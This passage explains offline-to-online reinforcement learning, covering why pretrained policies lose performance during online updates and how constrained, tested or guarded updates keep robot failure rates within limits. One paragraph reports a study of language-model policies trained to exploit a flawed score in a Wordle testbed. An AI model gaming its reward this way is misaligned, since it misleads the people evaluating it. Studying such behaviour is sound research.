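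*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) compared four offline methods on a simulated task in which a robot arm uses camera images to pick up the right object and is rewarded only if it succeeds. All four policies reached about half of the maximum return by the end of offline training. During online updates, three policies, including the IQL and TD3+BC ones, improved slowly. The CQL policy got worse and needed a large amount of new experience to return to the level it had reached offline.

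CQL's Q-values may explain the drop in performance. At the end of offline training, its average estimate on the dataset was far below the true return. The estimate jumped when online updates began, and performance recovered over the same period that the estimates reached their true scale.

Suppose that in some state the warehouse arm can use a familiar grasp, which succeeds 80% of the time, or a sideways push, which succeeds 30% of the time. Pessimistic training gives them estimated values of 0.10 and 0.05. The order is right, so the policy uses the grasp. Online, the arm tries the push a few times and learns its correct value of 0.30. The push now has the higher estimate, so the policy switches to it. The success rate stays at 30% until the arm has tried the grasp often enough to raise its estimate above 0.30. In practice the arm also keeps using the grasp at first, so both estimates rise,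 and the policy gets worse wherever the poor action's estimate rises faster.

The mistake in this example comes from comparing a lower bound for one action with an ordinary estimate for another. Neither offline estimate breaks a guarantee, since 0.10 is a correct lower bound on 0.80. A stronger penalty makes the bound more likely to hold, but it also makes this mistake more likely. If offline training had valued the grasp at 0.40, the push's estimate could not have exceeded it.

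### Keeping values above a reference

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy is to stop the estimates from falling too low. They call a Q-function *calibrated* with respect to a reference policy $\mu$ if, for every state in the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] \ge V^\mu(s).$$

The learned policy's estimated value must be at least the true value of the reference policy. The reference is the behaviour policy, which produced the recorded data, so the records already show how well it did. Adding up the rewards in the rest of an attempt gives an estimate of the behaviour policy's value at each recorded state. On a set of kitchen tasks, using a neural network fitted to these totals instead hardly changed the results.

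Their method, Cal-QL, changes one line of CQL. The part of the objective that pushes values down becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)].$$

Once $Q(s,a)$ is below $V^\mu(s)$, lowering it further does not change the maximum of the two, so the downward push stops. With neural networks, this does not guarantee calibration in every state, but Nakamoto and colleagues found it was enough for calibration on average over the dataset.

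If the human operator who supplied the warehouse data succeeds 60% of the time from the state in the example, the estimate for the grasp should stay at or above 0.60. The push, with a value of 0.30, can then no longer overtake it. A third action with a value of 0.70 still could, but switching to it would lose only 0.10 in value. As long as the estimates for new actions are accurate, the policy can switch only to actions with a higher value than the operator's 0.60.

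The theorem concerns *regret*, the total shortfall from the best policy over $K$ rounds of online learning. Regret splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_0) - \max_a Q^k(s_0,a)\big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q^k(s_0,a) - V^{\pi^k}(s_0)\big].$$

The first sum grows when the estimates are below the best policy's value, and the second when they are above what the current policy earns. Pessimism keeps the second sum small but can make the first one large, while calibration limits the first. For an idealised version of Cal-QL, Nakamoto and colleagues prove that with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most

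$$\min\Big\{C^\mu_{\pi^*} H\sqrt{dK\log|\mathcal{F}|},\;\; K\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_0)-V^\mu(s_0)\big] + H\sqrt{d_\mu K\log|\mathcal{F}|}\Big\}.$$

The first limit has the same form as the bound for Hy-Q in the previous section, with a coverage factor $C^\mu_{\pi^*}$ that is no larger. The second limit is new, and its $d_\mu$ measures the complexity of the calibrated Q-functions alone. It doesn't depend on coverage, but it adds the reference policy's shortfall in every round.

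Suppose that $H\sqrt{d\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ and its counterpart with $d_\mu$ both equal 1, the coverage factor is 5, and the reference policy falls 0.05 short of the best policy. After 100 rounds, the first limit is 50 and the second is 15. After 10,000 rounds, the first is 500 and the second is 600. A good reference policy therefore improves the guarantee mostly in the early rounds, which is when the drop occurs. As with Hy-Q, though, the theorem limits only the total over all rounds.

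Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on 11 tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100, before and after online updates, for three of the tasks and for all 11 together. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard online algorithm that encourages varied actions and uses no pessimism about missing data.

| Task | CQL throughout | IQL throughout | CQL, then SAC | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 55 → 13 | 88 → 92 | 48 → 10 | 79 → 99 |
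| Kitchen, mixed data | 56 → 50 | 48 → 48 | 59 → 1 | 38 → 80 |
| Walking robot in a large maze, diverse data | 25 → 87 | 40 → 59 | 36 → 0 | 33 → 95 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 42 → 29 | 44 → 90 |

Dropping pessimism when online updates began lowered the average score from 42 to 29. Cal-QL also had the lowest average regret per step, at 0.22 (1 is the worst), compared with 0.38 for IQL and 0.41 for CQL. Its policies therefore did better during learning as well as at the end.

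Another experiment links unlearning to narrow data. In one maze dataset, a scripted controller always walked from the same starting point to the same goal. After training on these data, CQL's values were much too low, and its performance dropped when online updates began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. On a diverse dataset for the same kind of maze, the two methods behaved almost identically because CQL's values were already above the reference. The narrow case matters for a cautious developer, whose records may come from a few experts doing the task in one approved way.

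### Other causes of the drop

Low value estimates cannot explain every drop in performance, because some offline methods do not lower them the way CQL does. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two changes that can occur at the switch to online training. An *evaluation mismatch* occurs when the online algorithm estimates values by a different rule, as when training switches from CQL to SAC. An *improvement mismatch* occurs when a constraint that had offset errors in the value estimates no longer applies to the policy.

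TD3+BC illustrates an improvement mismatch. In the earlier one-state example, the imitation term limited how far an erroneous value estimate could move the policy. If the online algorithm drops that term, the policy moves to the largest action available, even though the value network has not changed.

Luo and colleagues first tried to correct only the values. They retrained the value network to evaluate the offline policy without pessimism, then let SAC and TD3 improve the policy. Performance fell sharply and did not recover. They got stable results only after also making the values agree with the policy's preferences. For SAC, their method takes the offline policy's most likely action $\dot a$ as an anchor and caps the value of every other action at

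$$Q(s,\dot a) - \alpha\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{off}}(\dot a|s) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{off}}(a|s)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly SAC favours varied actions. If the anchor has probability 0.9 and value 0.80, an alternative with probability 0.1 gets a value of at most 0.36 when $\alpha = 0.2$. The cap assumes that the offline policy ranks actions correctly, so a good action that the policy rarely takes also starts with a low value.

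Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, give almost the opposite explanation to Nakamoto and colleagues. Offline training makes values conservative only in states that the dataset contains. In other states, the network's estimates can be arbitrary, and some will be much too high. In their example, one action is good and the other leads to a state missing from the data. The offline policy takes the good action. Online, it eventually tries the other one, reaches the missing state and bootstraps from an inflated estimate there. The poor action then seems better, and the policy repeats it until enough experience corrects the values.

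To look for overestimation in practice, they trained policies with InAC, an offline method that avoids bootstrapping from unrecorded actions, and then switched to SAC. After 10,000 updates, SAC had moved the policies towards actions that the offline value network rated highly but the offline policy had avoided. Cal-QL's floor would not prevent this kind of error, because it raises estimates that are too low but does not lower overestimated values of unfamiliar states. The two explanations are compatible. In both, the value estimates for familiar and unfamiliar actions have different errors, which lead the policy to favor the unfamiliar action.

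### Falling further from a better start

Wang and colleagues measure the drop relative to the starting performance $p_0$:

$$\frac{\min(p_1,p_2,\dots)-p_0}{p_0},$$

where $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the returns during online learning. They trained policies on datasets of three different qualities for three simulated locomotion tasks, then updated them with SAC. On the running robot, better starting policies had larger drops. On the other two tasks, every policy fell to nearly the level of random behaviour before recovering. They conclude that drops tend to be worse when the offline policy is better. Part of this is arithmetic. If two policies start at 90 and 45 and both fall to 9, the measure gives −0.9 and −0.8, because the better policy had more to lose.

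Methods meant to protect the starting policy did not reliably prevent the drop either. Wang and colleagues tested three of them, starting from near-optimal policies. One kept a frozen copy of the offline policy, one penalised changes to the policy, and one used an ensemble of value networks. Each lost performance in at least one of two environments. Continuing with a conservative offline algorithm such as InAC largely avoided the drop, but in some environments its final performance was far below SAC's.

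Whether a policy recovers can depend on how long online training continues. Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, studied agents that collect their own data with SAC, train offline on those data and then resume online learning. When the last stage ran for 400,000 or 450,000 steps, IQL updates lowered the average score in almost all of 12 environments. When they extended that stage to a million steps for the hopping robot, performance collapsed at first but later recovered and finished above its starting level.

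Such a collapse may not show in the final scores. On a scale where 100 is the score of SAC trained for the whole budget, the hopper's two averages were 108.4 and 121.0 before online updates and 102.5 and 120.1 at the end of the shorter runs.

Cal-QL was also less reliable in this study than on its original benchmark. Su and colleagues ran it with two kinds of self-collected dataset in each environment, and online updates raised the average score in 12 of the 24 cases. On one kitchen task, the score fell from 114.8 to 41.2 with one dataset and from 141.7 to 25.3 with the other. The original experiment on that task used human demonstrations, about three times as many online steps, and a reward that kept counting every completed subtask. When Su and colleagues adopted that reward, one score still fell by 42%, but the other rose by 10%. The change to CQL's objective can therefore help a lot,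 but it does not guarantee a smooth transition.

A temporary drop may be worth accepting if failures only waste time. Suppose an arm succeeds in 80% of attempts, falls to 30% for 100 attempts, and then reaches 90%. It loses about 50 successes during the drop and needs another 500 attempts to make them up. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital's heating and cooling system, where patients and staff would have to live through the drop. Later gains in efficiency would not compensate a patient for a dangerously cold ward.

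### Three regimes

Results like these are hard to combine into one recommendation, since a method that works on one task can fail completely on another. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the best method depends on whether the pretrained policy or the dataset performs better. Let $J(\pi_0)$ be the pretrained policy's return and $J(\pi_{\mathcal D})$ the average return in the dataset. The offline baseline is the higher of the two:

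$$J^*_{\mathrm{off}} = \max\big(J(\pi_0),\,J(\pi_{\mathcal D})\big).$$

If $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_N$ are the policies during online learning, *stability* is the worst performance relative to this baseline, and *plasticity* is the gap between the best and worst performance:

$$\text{Stability} = \min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*_{\mathrm{off}}, \qquad \text{Plasticity} = \max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n).$$

The best performance is the baseline plus stability plus plasticity. If the dataset averages 0.5 and a policy starts at 0.7, falls to 0.3 and later peaks at 0.9, its stability is −0.4 and its plasticity is 0.6. Plasticity can be high even when a policy has learned nothing useful. A policy that starts at 0.9, falls to 0.1 and never recovers has a plasticity of 0.8, because its starting score counts as its best.

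Li and colleagues predict that online learning should stay close to the pretrained policy when that policy is better than the dataset, and keep using the dataset when the dataset is better. If the two are about equal, either approach should work. They tested these predictions on 21 dataset-task pairs with three pretraining methods: Cal-QL, a refined version of TD3+BC, and behaviour cloning. They ran each of the 63 resulting settings with ten random seeds.

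Two of the online methods stayed close to the offline-trained policy. One collected 5,000 steps of experience with it before making any updates, and the other kept the penalty from offline training. Two other methods drew half of each training batch from the offline dataset, and one of these also reset its networks to random values. In each setting, Li and colleagues compared the better method from each pair.

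| Which methods did better online | Policy better than data | About equal | Data better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that stay close to the policy | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Those that use the dataset | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The predictions held in 45 of the 63 settings and were reversed in three. Always choosing the methods that stay close to the policy would have been right in only 27, so comparing the policy with the data is informative. Li and colleagues counted results as "about equal" if they differed by no more than 0.05, on a scale where expert performance is about 1. With a margin of 0.1, the predictions held in 37 settings.

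The comparison uses performance near the end of training, so a correct prediction is only weak evidence of how far performance fell earlier. The stability scores are more relevant to that drop. The next table gives averages over 500,000 online steps for the 32 settings in which the pretrained policy was better than its data. Improvement is the best performance at any point minus the offline baseline.

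| Online method | Stability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard online algorithm | −0.40 | 0.43 |
| Collecting experience before updating | −0.39 | 0.47 |
| Keeping the offline penalty | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Offline data in each batch | −0.38 | 0.42 |
| Offline data and reset networks | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Offline penalty and offline data | −0.12 | 0.27 |

The methods with the smallest drops also improved the least. Even the most stable combination fell by 0.12 on average, and results varied widely between settings. Each score compares average returns measured every 5,000 steps, so it can miss short drops and doesn't show the worst individual episode.

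Another weakness of the stability score is that it can be low even when updates do no harm, if the data are better than the initial policy. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, every recorded attempt succeeded, but the policy trained with Cal-QL succeeded only 11% of the time. Its stability could be no better than −0.89, even if no update ever made it worse. A measure of unlearning should therefore also compare the worst performance with the initial policy's performance, $J(\pi_0)$.

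### Warm starts and gradual handovers

*Warm-Start RL*, a method Li and colleagues discuss, relies on collecting experience before the first update. It keeps the pretrained policy but discards the offline dataset. On a large maze task, it did far better than a method that started from random networks and kept the dataset. On a task where a robot hand moves a ball, the other method did better. The pretrained maze policy was better than its data, but almost every policy trained on the ball data failed, even though all the recorded attempts had succeeded.

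In the table above, a warm-up of 5,000 steps barely changed the average drop, although in principle it should reduce unlearning by giving the value network new evidence about familiar actions before the policy changes. The warm-up mainly helped policies reach a higher peak later. Discarding the offline data can also make old value estimates inaccurate. In one representative setting where the dataset was better than the policy, the value network's error on the offline data exceeded 1,000 during the first 100,000 steps after a warm-up, and its Q-values diverged.

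*Jump-start* methods limit how much of each attempt a new, exploring policy controls. The offline policy acts first, and the exploring policy takes over near the end, when a mistake has less time to cause further problems. If performance doesn't drop, the exploring policy takes over earlier in later attempts. In a 20-step grasp, it might control only the last step at first, then the last two, and so on.

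Wang and colleagues found that this approach needed different settings for good and mediocre starting policies, and that choosing the right setting required trials in the real environment. Their *Automatic Jump Start* instead estimates the value of each handover point from the offline and online data. It also keeps improving the offline policy with InAC while SAC trains the exploring one. Across nine combinations of robot and dataset, its performance dropped only slightly more than InAC's, and its final improvement was similar to SAC's. When the offline policy for the running robot was near-optimal, the exploring policy controlled fewer than 100 of 1,000 steps. But the handover relies on a learned value estimate that isn't lowered to account for uncertainty, so it lacks the guarantee that conservative exploration offers.

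*From Static Constraints to Dynamic Adaptation* (2026) introduces DARE (Dynamic Alignment for Relaxation), which chooses a learning rule for each training example. Many methods apply one rule to offline data and another to online data, but an online policy may still produce actions much like those in the offline data. DARE instead uses a model of past behaviour to sort examples from both stages. It applies a cautious rule to examples that resemble past behaviour and a looser one to examples that can help the policy improve. The paper reports more stable learning and better final performance than strong competing methods on D4RL. However, DARE sorts examples by how familiar the behaviour is, and an unfamiliar action can be either useful or dangerous.

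A developer must also choose which policy to update. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that it is often impossible to know in advance whether a pretrained policy will improve. They train several candidates offline, estimate their values from existing data, and divide a limited amount of online experience among the promising ones. They report improvements over existing approaches on several benchmarks. Their method reduces the risk of committing to a policy that never improves, but the developer must still run policies that may perform badly.

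### Training a policy to adapt

Most of these methods accept a conservative offline policy and try to manage the switch to online updates. The 2026 position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that if a policy will keep learning, the goal of offline training should instead be an *adaptive policy prior*, a starting policy that is good at improving through experience. According to the paper, such a policy needs three abilities: memory, to use what has happened so far; exploration, to keep uncertain actions available; and self-correction, to change course when an action turns out badly.

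The main argument is that useful actions can become too rare for online learning to recover. Conservative training gives almost no probability to actions outside the data, and online learning can then narrow the range further by reinforcing what the policy already does. If a policy takes a useful action with probability one in a million, it has about a one-in-three chance of trying it at all in 400,000 visits to the relevant state. With a probability of 1%, it would usually try the action within a few hundred visits. Stronger exploration or longer training can also recover rare actions, but according to the position paper, preparing the policy offline often takes fewer resources.

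During online updates, the policy will also try more actions whose results nobody knows. Self-correction may prevent further damage from these actions, but it can't undo damage already done. Suppose the warehouse arm takes an unfamiliar action with probability 1% at each of 20 steps. About 18% of its attempts will then include at least one such action. If one in ten of those attempts breaks an object, the arm will break about 18 objects per 1,000 attempts, compared with the limit of 5 in the earlier example.

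The position paper argues that adaptability and safety do not conflict, because a policy can stay risk-averse while it learns from new evidence. The argument is more convincing for memory and self-correction than for exploration. A hospital heating system could detect that one ward cools faster than the records suggest and start heating it earlier, without deliberately testing unfamiliar settings. Refusing all adaptation also has risks, because a policy that never deviates from its data may be unprepared when a ward cools in a way the records do not cover.

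The companion post *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* is more explicit about the limits of the advice. It says conservatism is appropriate when a policy must act without further adaptation, and that trying unseen actions can be unacceptable in healthcare or finance. For robots and digital environments, it suggests exploration can be made safe with measures such as penalties for uncertainty. Those penalties would restore some of the conservatism the position paper argues for relaxing, and they would protect the robot only where its uncertainty estimates identify the dangerous actions. An operator who cannot accept one bad episode would need to test whether the estimates do this before allowing the policy to explore.

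## Keeping safety limits in force during online updates

During online updates, a policy's return can rise while it breaks more objects, so a limit on breakages needs its own measure of cost. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward and $J_c(\pi)$ the expected total cost, constrained training looks for

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

If the cost is 1 for a failed attempt and 0 for any other, $J_c$ is the failure rate and $d$ is the highest failure rate the developer accepts.

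### Caution about cost

Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty. They maximise $J_r - \lambda(J_c - d)$ and raise $\lambda$ while the cost $J_c$ is above the limit $d$. The policy can exceed the limit while $\lambda$ is still adjusting. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) note in *FOSP* that online safe algorithms often cause early violations when they take over a policy trained offline, probably because the new data differ from the old.

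Cost estimates, like reward estimates, are least reliable where data are thin, but a cautious algorithm adds the uncertainty to cost and subtracts it from reward. Suppose the failure limit is 10%. A familiar grasp has an estimated failure rate of 4%, give or take 1 point, and a lunge absent from the data has an estimated rate of 2%, give or take 9 points. Adding the uncertainty gives 5% for the grasp and 11% for the lunge, so only the grasp is within the limit. Subtracting it would make the lunge appear never to fail. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies both corrections, underestimating reward and overestimating cost.

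If the cost estimates are high enough everywhere, a policy whose estimated cost is within the limit also stays within it in reality. This requires a large enough penalty, which is as hard to guarantee for a neural network's cost estimates as for its reward estimates. The developer also has to estimate the cost again after each online update.

### Testing a failure rate

The most direct check is to run the policy and count failures. Suppose it fails in 8 of 200 attempts, a rate of 4%. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent costs between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound that is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$:

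$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of attempts. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 200 attempts, the bound is 12.7%, so the policy fails a test against a 10% limit. With 40 failures in 1,000 attempts, the observed rate is still 4% but the bound is 7.9%, and the policy passes.

Whether the policy passes also depends on the choice of bound. Each attempt here either fails or doesn't, so the developer could use the exact binomial bound, which is about 7.1% after 200 attempts and would let the policy pass. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound because it also covers costs that can take any value between 0 and 1.

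A test like this must be repeated after each update, and each repetition exposes people or equipment to an untested policy. A policy that passes with a 4% failure rate over 1,000 attempts has failed 40 times. Developers would therefore like to judge the new policy from an earlier policy's records.

### What old logs can show about a new policy

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates one policy's performance from another policy's records. A standard method, importance sampling, gives each recorded trajectory a weight equal to the probability ratio between the new policy $\pi'$ and the policy $\pi_b$ that collected the data:

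$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one get more weight. If the old policy could have taken every action that the new one takes, the weighted average return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turn such estimates into a lower confidence bound on that return.

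The weights become very uneven over long tasks. The *effective sample size*, about $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, is roughly the number of trajectories from the new policy that would be as informative as the weighted records. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 at every step, whatever happened before, then $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 1.05^T$.

| Steps in the task | Average squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 trajectories |
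|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 952 |
| 20 | 2.65 | 377 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 87 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 8 |

A modest update can produce an average of 1.05, for example if the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them 61% and 39% of the time. After 100 such steps, 1,000 trajectories are equivalent to about 8. Even if none of those 8 had failed, Hoeffding's bound on the failure rate would be about 44%.

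An exploratory post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, measured this collapse with a small language model that played a word-guessing game. The logs held 2,000 games from one policy. For a new policy that had changed little, the effective sample size was 64% of the logs, and the estimated score of 0.397 fell between the two scores obtained by running it, 0.385 and 0.401. The effective sample size was only 3% for a policy that had improved by a larger amount, and 0% for three policies trained to exploit a flawed score. A low effective sample size therefore showed that the logs were inadequate for evaluating the new policy, but not whether the policy had changed for better or worse. The study used one random seed, a closed list of 156 words and games of at most six guesses, so it demonstrates the collapse but does not estimate how often it happens.

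When the logs lack some of the new policy's actions, importance-weighted averages come out too low. This makes reward estimates cautious, but it is dangerous for costs because an unsafe policy can look safe. Suppose every logged attempt used a grasp that never breaks anything, and the updated policy replaces it 30% of the time with a lunge that always breaks something. The weighted breakage rate is 0 because the logs contain no breakages. The developer can instead estimate the share of attempts *without* a breakage. Each logged grasp has a weight of 0.7, so this estimate is 70%, and subtracting it from 100% gives the correct breakage rate of 30%.

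### Accepting an update only after a test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use this kind of evaluation to decide whether to accept a new policy. The user chooses a minimum performance $\rho_-$ and an error probability $\delta$. Their algorithm may return a policy worse than $\rho_-$ with probability at most $\delta$. If performance is the share of attempts without a failure, $\rho_- = 0.9$ expresses the 10% failure limit. The algorithm works as follows:

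1. Put a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that is likely to perform well and pass the test.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho_-$. Otherwise return no policy.

The separate test set prevents a selection effect. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, the chance of a mistake could be as high as $2\delta$, and a real search compares far more than two policies.

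Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the bound. The first is a concentration inequality similar to Hoeffding's, but designed for importance-weighted returns, which can be extremely large. It caps large values before averaging and introduces no false assumptions, but it is very conservative. In 100,000 simulated trials at each sample size, with an allowed error rate of 5%, it produced no errors. The other two, a $t$-test and a bootstrap that resamples the data, usually need less data, but their error rates can exceed the allowed rate $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them "semi-safe".

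Like the offline bounds, all three also assume that the environment stays the same. If it changes, the calculated probability is only approximate.

Each update adds another chance of accepting an unsafe policy. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the original paper's upper bound on the probability of ever accepting one over $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound is 50% after 10 rounds and 100% after 20, at which point it guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the probability after 20 would be at most 64%, but Thomas points out that they share training data and that nobody has shown whether the smaller bound holds.

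A developer can avoid this by making the tests stricter over time. Allowing an error probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$ in round $k$ keeps the total at or below 5% for any number of rounds. By Hoeffding's formula, the twentieth test then needs about three times as many direct trials as a single test at 5%. Each round also needs test records that were not used to choose the candidate. These can come from running the most recently accepted policy. For the records to remain informative, each new candidate then has to be close to that policy, but not to the original offline policy.

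### Putting the limit inside the update

Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), copies the baseline policy's probabilities for every action with too few records and optimises only over the rest. Suppose the threshold is 20 records and, in some state, the operator used one grasp 60 times, another 34 times and a lunge 6 times. The new policy keeps the lunge at 6% and gives the remaining 94% to the better grasp.

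For problems with finitely many states and actions, this limits how far the new policy's return can fall below the baseline's, with high probability. A higher threshold tightens the limit. But the limit is relative to the baseline, so if the lunge breaks objects, the new policy will keep breaking them at the operator's rate in that state. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas, Pineau and Laroche, 2021) adds safety constraints for finite problems.

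If the developer uses each new policy as the next baseline, the permitted losses add up. With a tolerance of 0.02 per update, ten updates could lower the return by 0.2 even if each one met its guarantee. Comparing every update with the original baseline prevents the losses from adding up, but the chances of error still add up, as they do in the work of Thomas and colleagues.

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, limits the predicted cost of each update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the new policy $\pi'$ from records of the current policy $\pi$, subject to

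$$J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\,A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \le \kappa.$$

Here $A_c^\pi$ is the extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average behaviour, and $\kappa$ limits the average change in the policy. As with the trust-region bound for reward, the prediction uses the states that the old policy visits. The real cost can therefore exceed the limit, by at most

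$$\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the new policy's largest average extra cost in any state. With $\kappa = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

The theorem holds for any number of updates, and the excess does not accumulate, because each update starts from a new measurement of the current policy's cost and uses the same limit $d$. But the measurement must be accurate, and the developer has to run each policy to get it, before knowing whether the policy exceeds the limit. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update with a stronger guarantee, but they replace it in practice because its steps would be too small.

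The practical algorithm adds more approximations, which *TRC* (2023) describes as linear for the reward and cost functions and quadratic for the KL divergence. Approximation errors can push the policy past its limits, so *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a related method, shrinks a proposed step until the constraints appear to hold, though this correction still depends on estimated costs.

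High-confidence policy improvement gives the most useful guarantee of these methods over repeated updates, provided that the developer divides the error probability among the updates and keeps collecting fresh test data. However, it may leave the policy unchanged for a long time. Thomas and colleagues compared it with conservative policy iteration, an older method with a theoretical guarantee of steady improvement. On a simple grid task, the older method needed more trajectories to make one change to the policy than their whole experiment used.

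### Checking each action against a rule

The methods so far evaluate a whole policy by its average, but another approach checks each action before the robot carries it out. This check can stay fixed while the policy changes, unlike a language model's refusals, which further training can alter. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called RLPD-GX. Its learner is trained to maximize reward without any safety penalty. A separate component, the guardian, has a rule $g(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ is permitted in state $s$ and 0 otherwise.

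If the learner proposes a forbidden action, the guardian replaces it with the nearest permitted one:

$$a^{\mathrm{exec}} = \arg\min_{a' :\, g(s,a')=1} \|a' - a\|^2.$$

For an arm with a speed limit of 0.3 metres per second, a proposed speed of 0.5 is reduced to 0.3. The algorithm stores the executed action and uses only permitted next actions to compute its value targets. Cai and colleagues call this restriction on value targets a *guarded backup*. It stops an inflated value estimate for a forbidden action from spreading to earlier steps.

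An ablation removed the guarded backup but kept the check on executed actions. On three Atari games, the resulting agent learned at first and then collapsed, and its value errors kept growing. It took about as long as the full system to commit its first violation, so an agent can stay within its rules while it loses the ability to do the task.

The guarded backup still evaluates a slightly different policy from the one the agent executes. Suppose the learner gives a forbidden action a probability of 50%, its nearest permitted neighbour 30% and another permitted action 20%. Projection replaces the forbidden action with its neighbour, so the agent takes the neighbour 80% of the time. The guarded backup instead rescales the permitted probabilities to 60% and 40%.

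On Atari-100k, a set of 26 games with a budget of 100,000 steps each, RLPD-GX averaged 3.02 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The best competing method averaged 2.69, and RLPD without the guardian and the other additions averaged 2.07. The top two methods had almost equal medians, 1.25 and 1.23, so a few games account for much of the lead in the average. In a safety test on Seaquest, RLPD-GX ran for a median of 9,634 steps before its first violation, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative.

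These results need independent confirmation. The 2025 paper has two appendix figures with the placeholder caption "ready to fill", and its scores for the same game differ between experiments. RLPD-GX scores 7,245 on Seaquest in the main comparison and 3,062 in the comparison of safety methods.

### Predicting failures and handing over control

A developer often cannot write down which actions will cause harm. Whether a push sends a ball over the edge of a table depends on its speed, its spin and the surface. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, learn the check from data. Before online updates begin, they train three components:

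- a task policy, from demonstrations of the task;
- a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next, from demonstrations of both success and failure;
- a recovery policy, from demonstrations of how to get out of trouble.

Online, the world model simulates the next few steps of the task policy's plan and adds up the predicted chances of failure, with later steps discounted. If the total is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Li and colleagues update only the task policy online, keeping the world model and recovery policy fixed to limit failures during exploration. They also had too little failure data to keep training the recovery policy.

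They compared this system with Uni-O4, a similar training method without failure prediction, on four simulated pushing and ball-kicking tasks. Failures fell by 43.6% on average, but many remained:

| Task | Failure episodes per million steps | With a simpler failure predictor | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
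| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a fragile vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The simpler predictor estimated long-term risk directly, without simulating the next steps. Compared with the full system, it did worst on the rolling-ball task, where an action's outcome takes time to appear.

On a real robot arm, the full system reduced failed state-action pairs by 73.1% over three tasks, each with 50 training episodes. The simulation reduction was measured in failed episodes, so the two are not directly comparable. Collecting the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes of human work per task.

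Li and colleagues also used CPO to update the same offline-trained policies. On the bounded pushing task, CPO's average return was 156, compared with 4,594 for their own method. On the task with the fragile object and the wall, it was −995, compared with 3,220. Despite its guarantee for individual updates, CPO was not a useful learner here. The comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show which method caused fewer failures.

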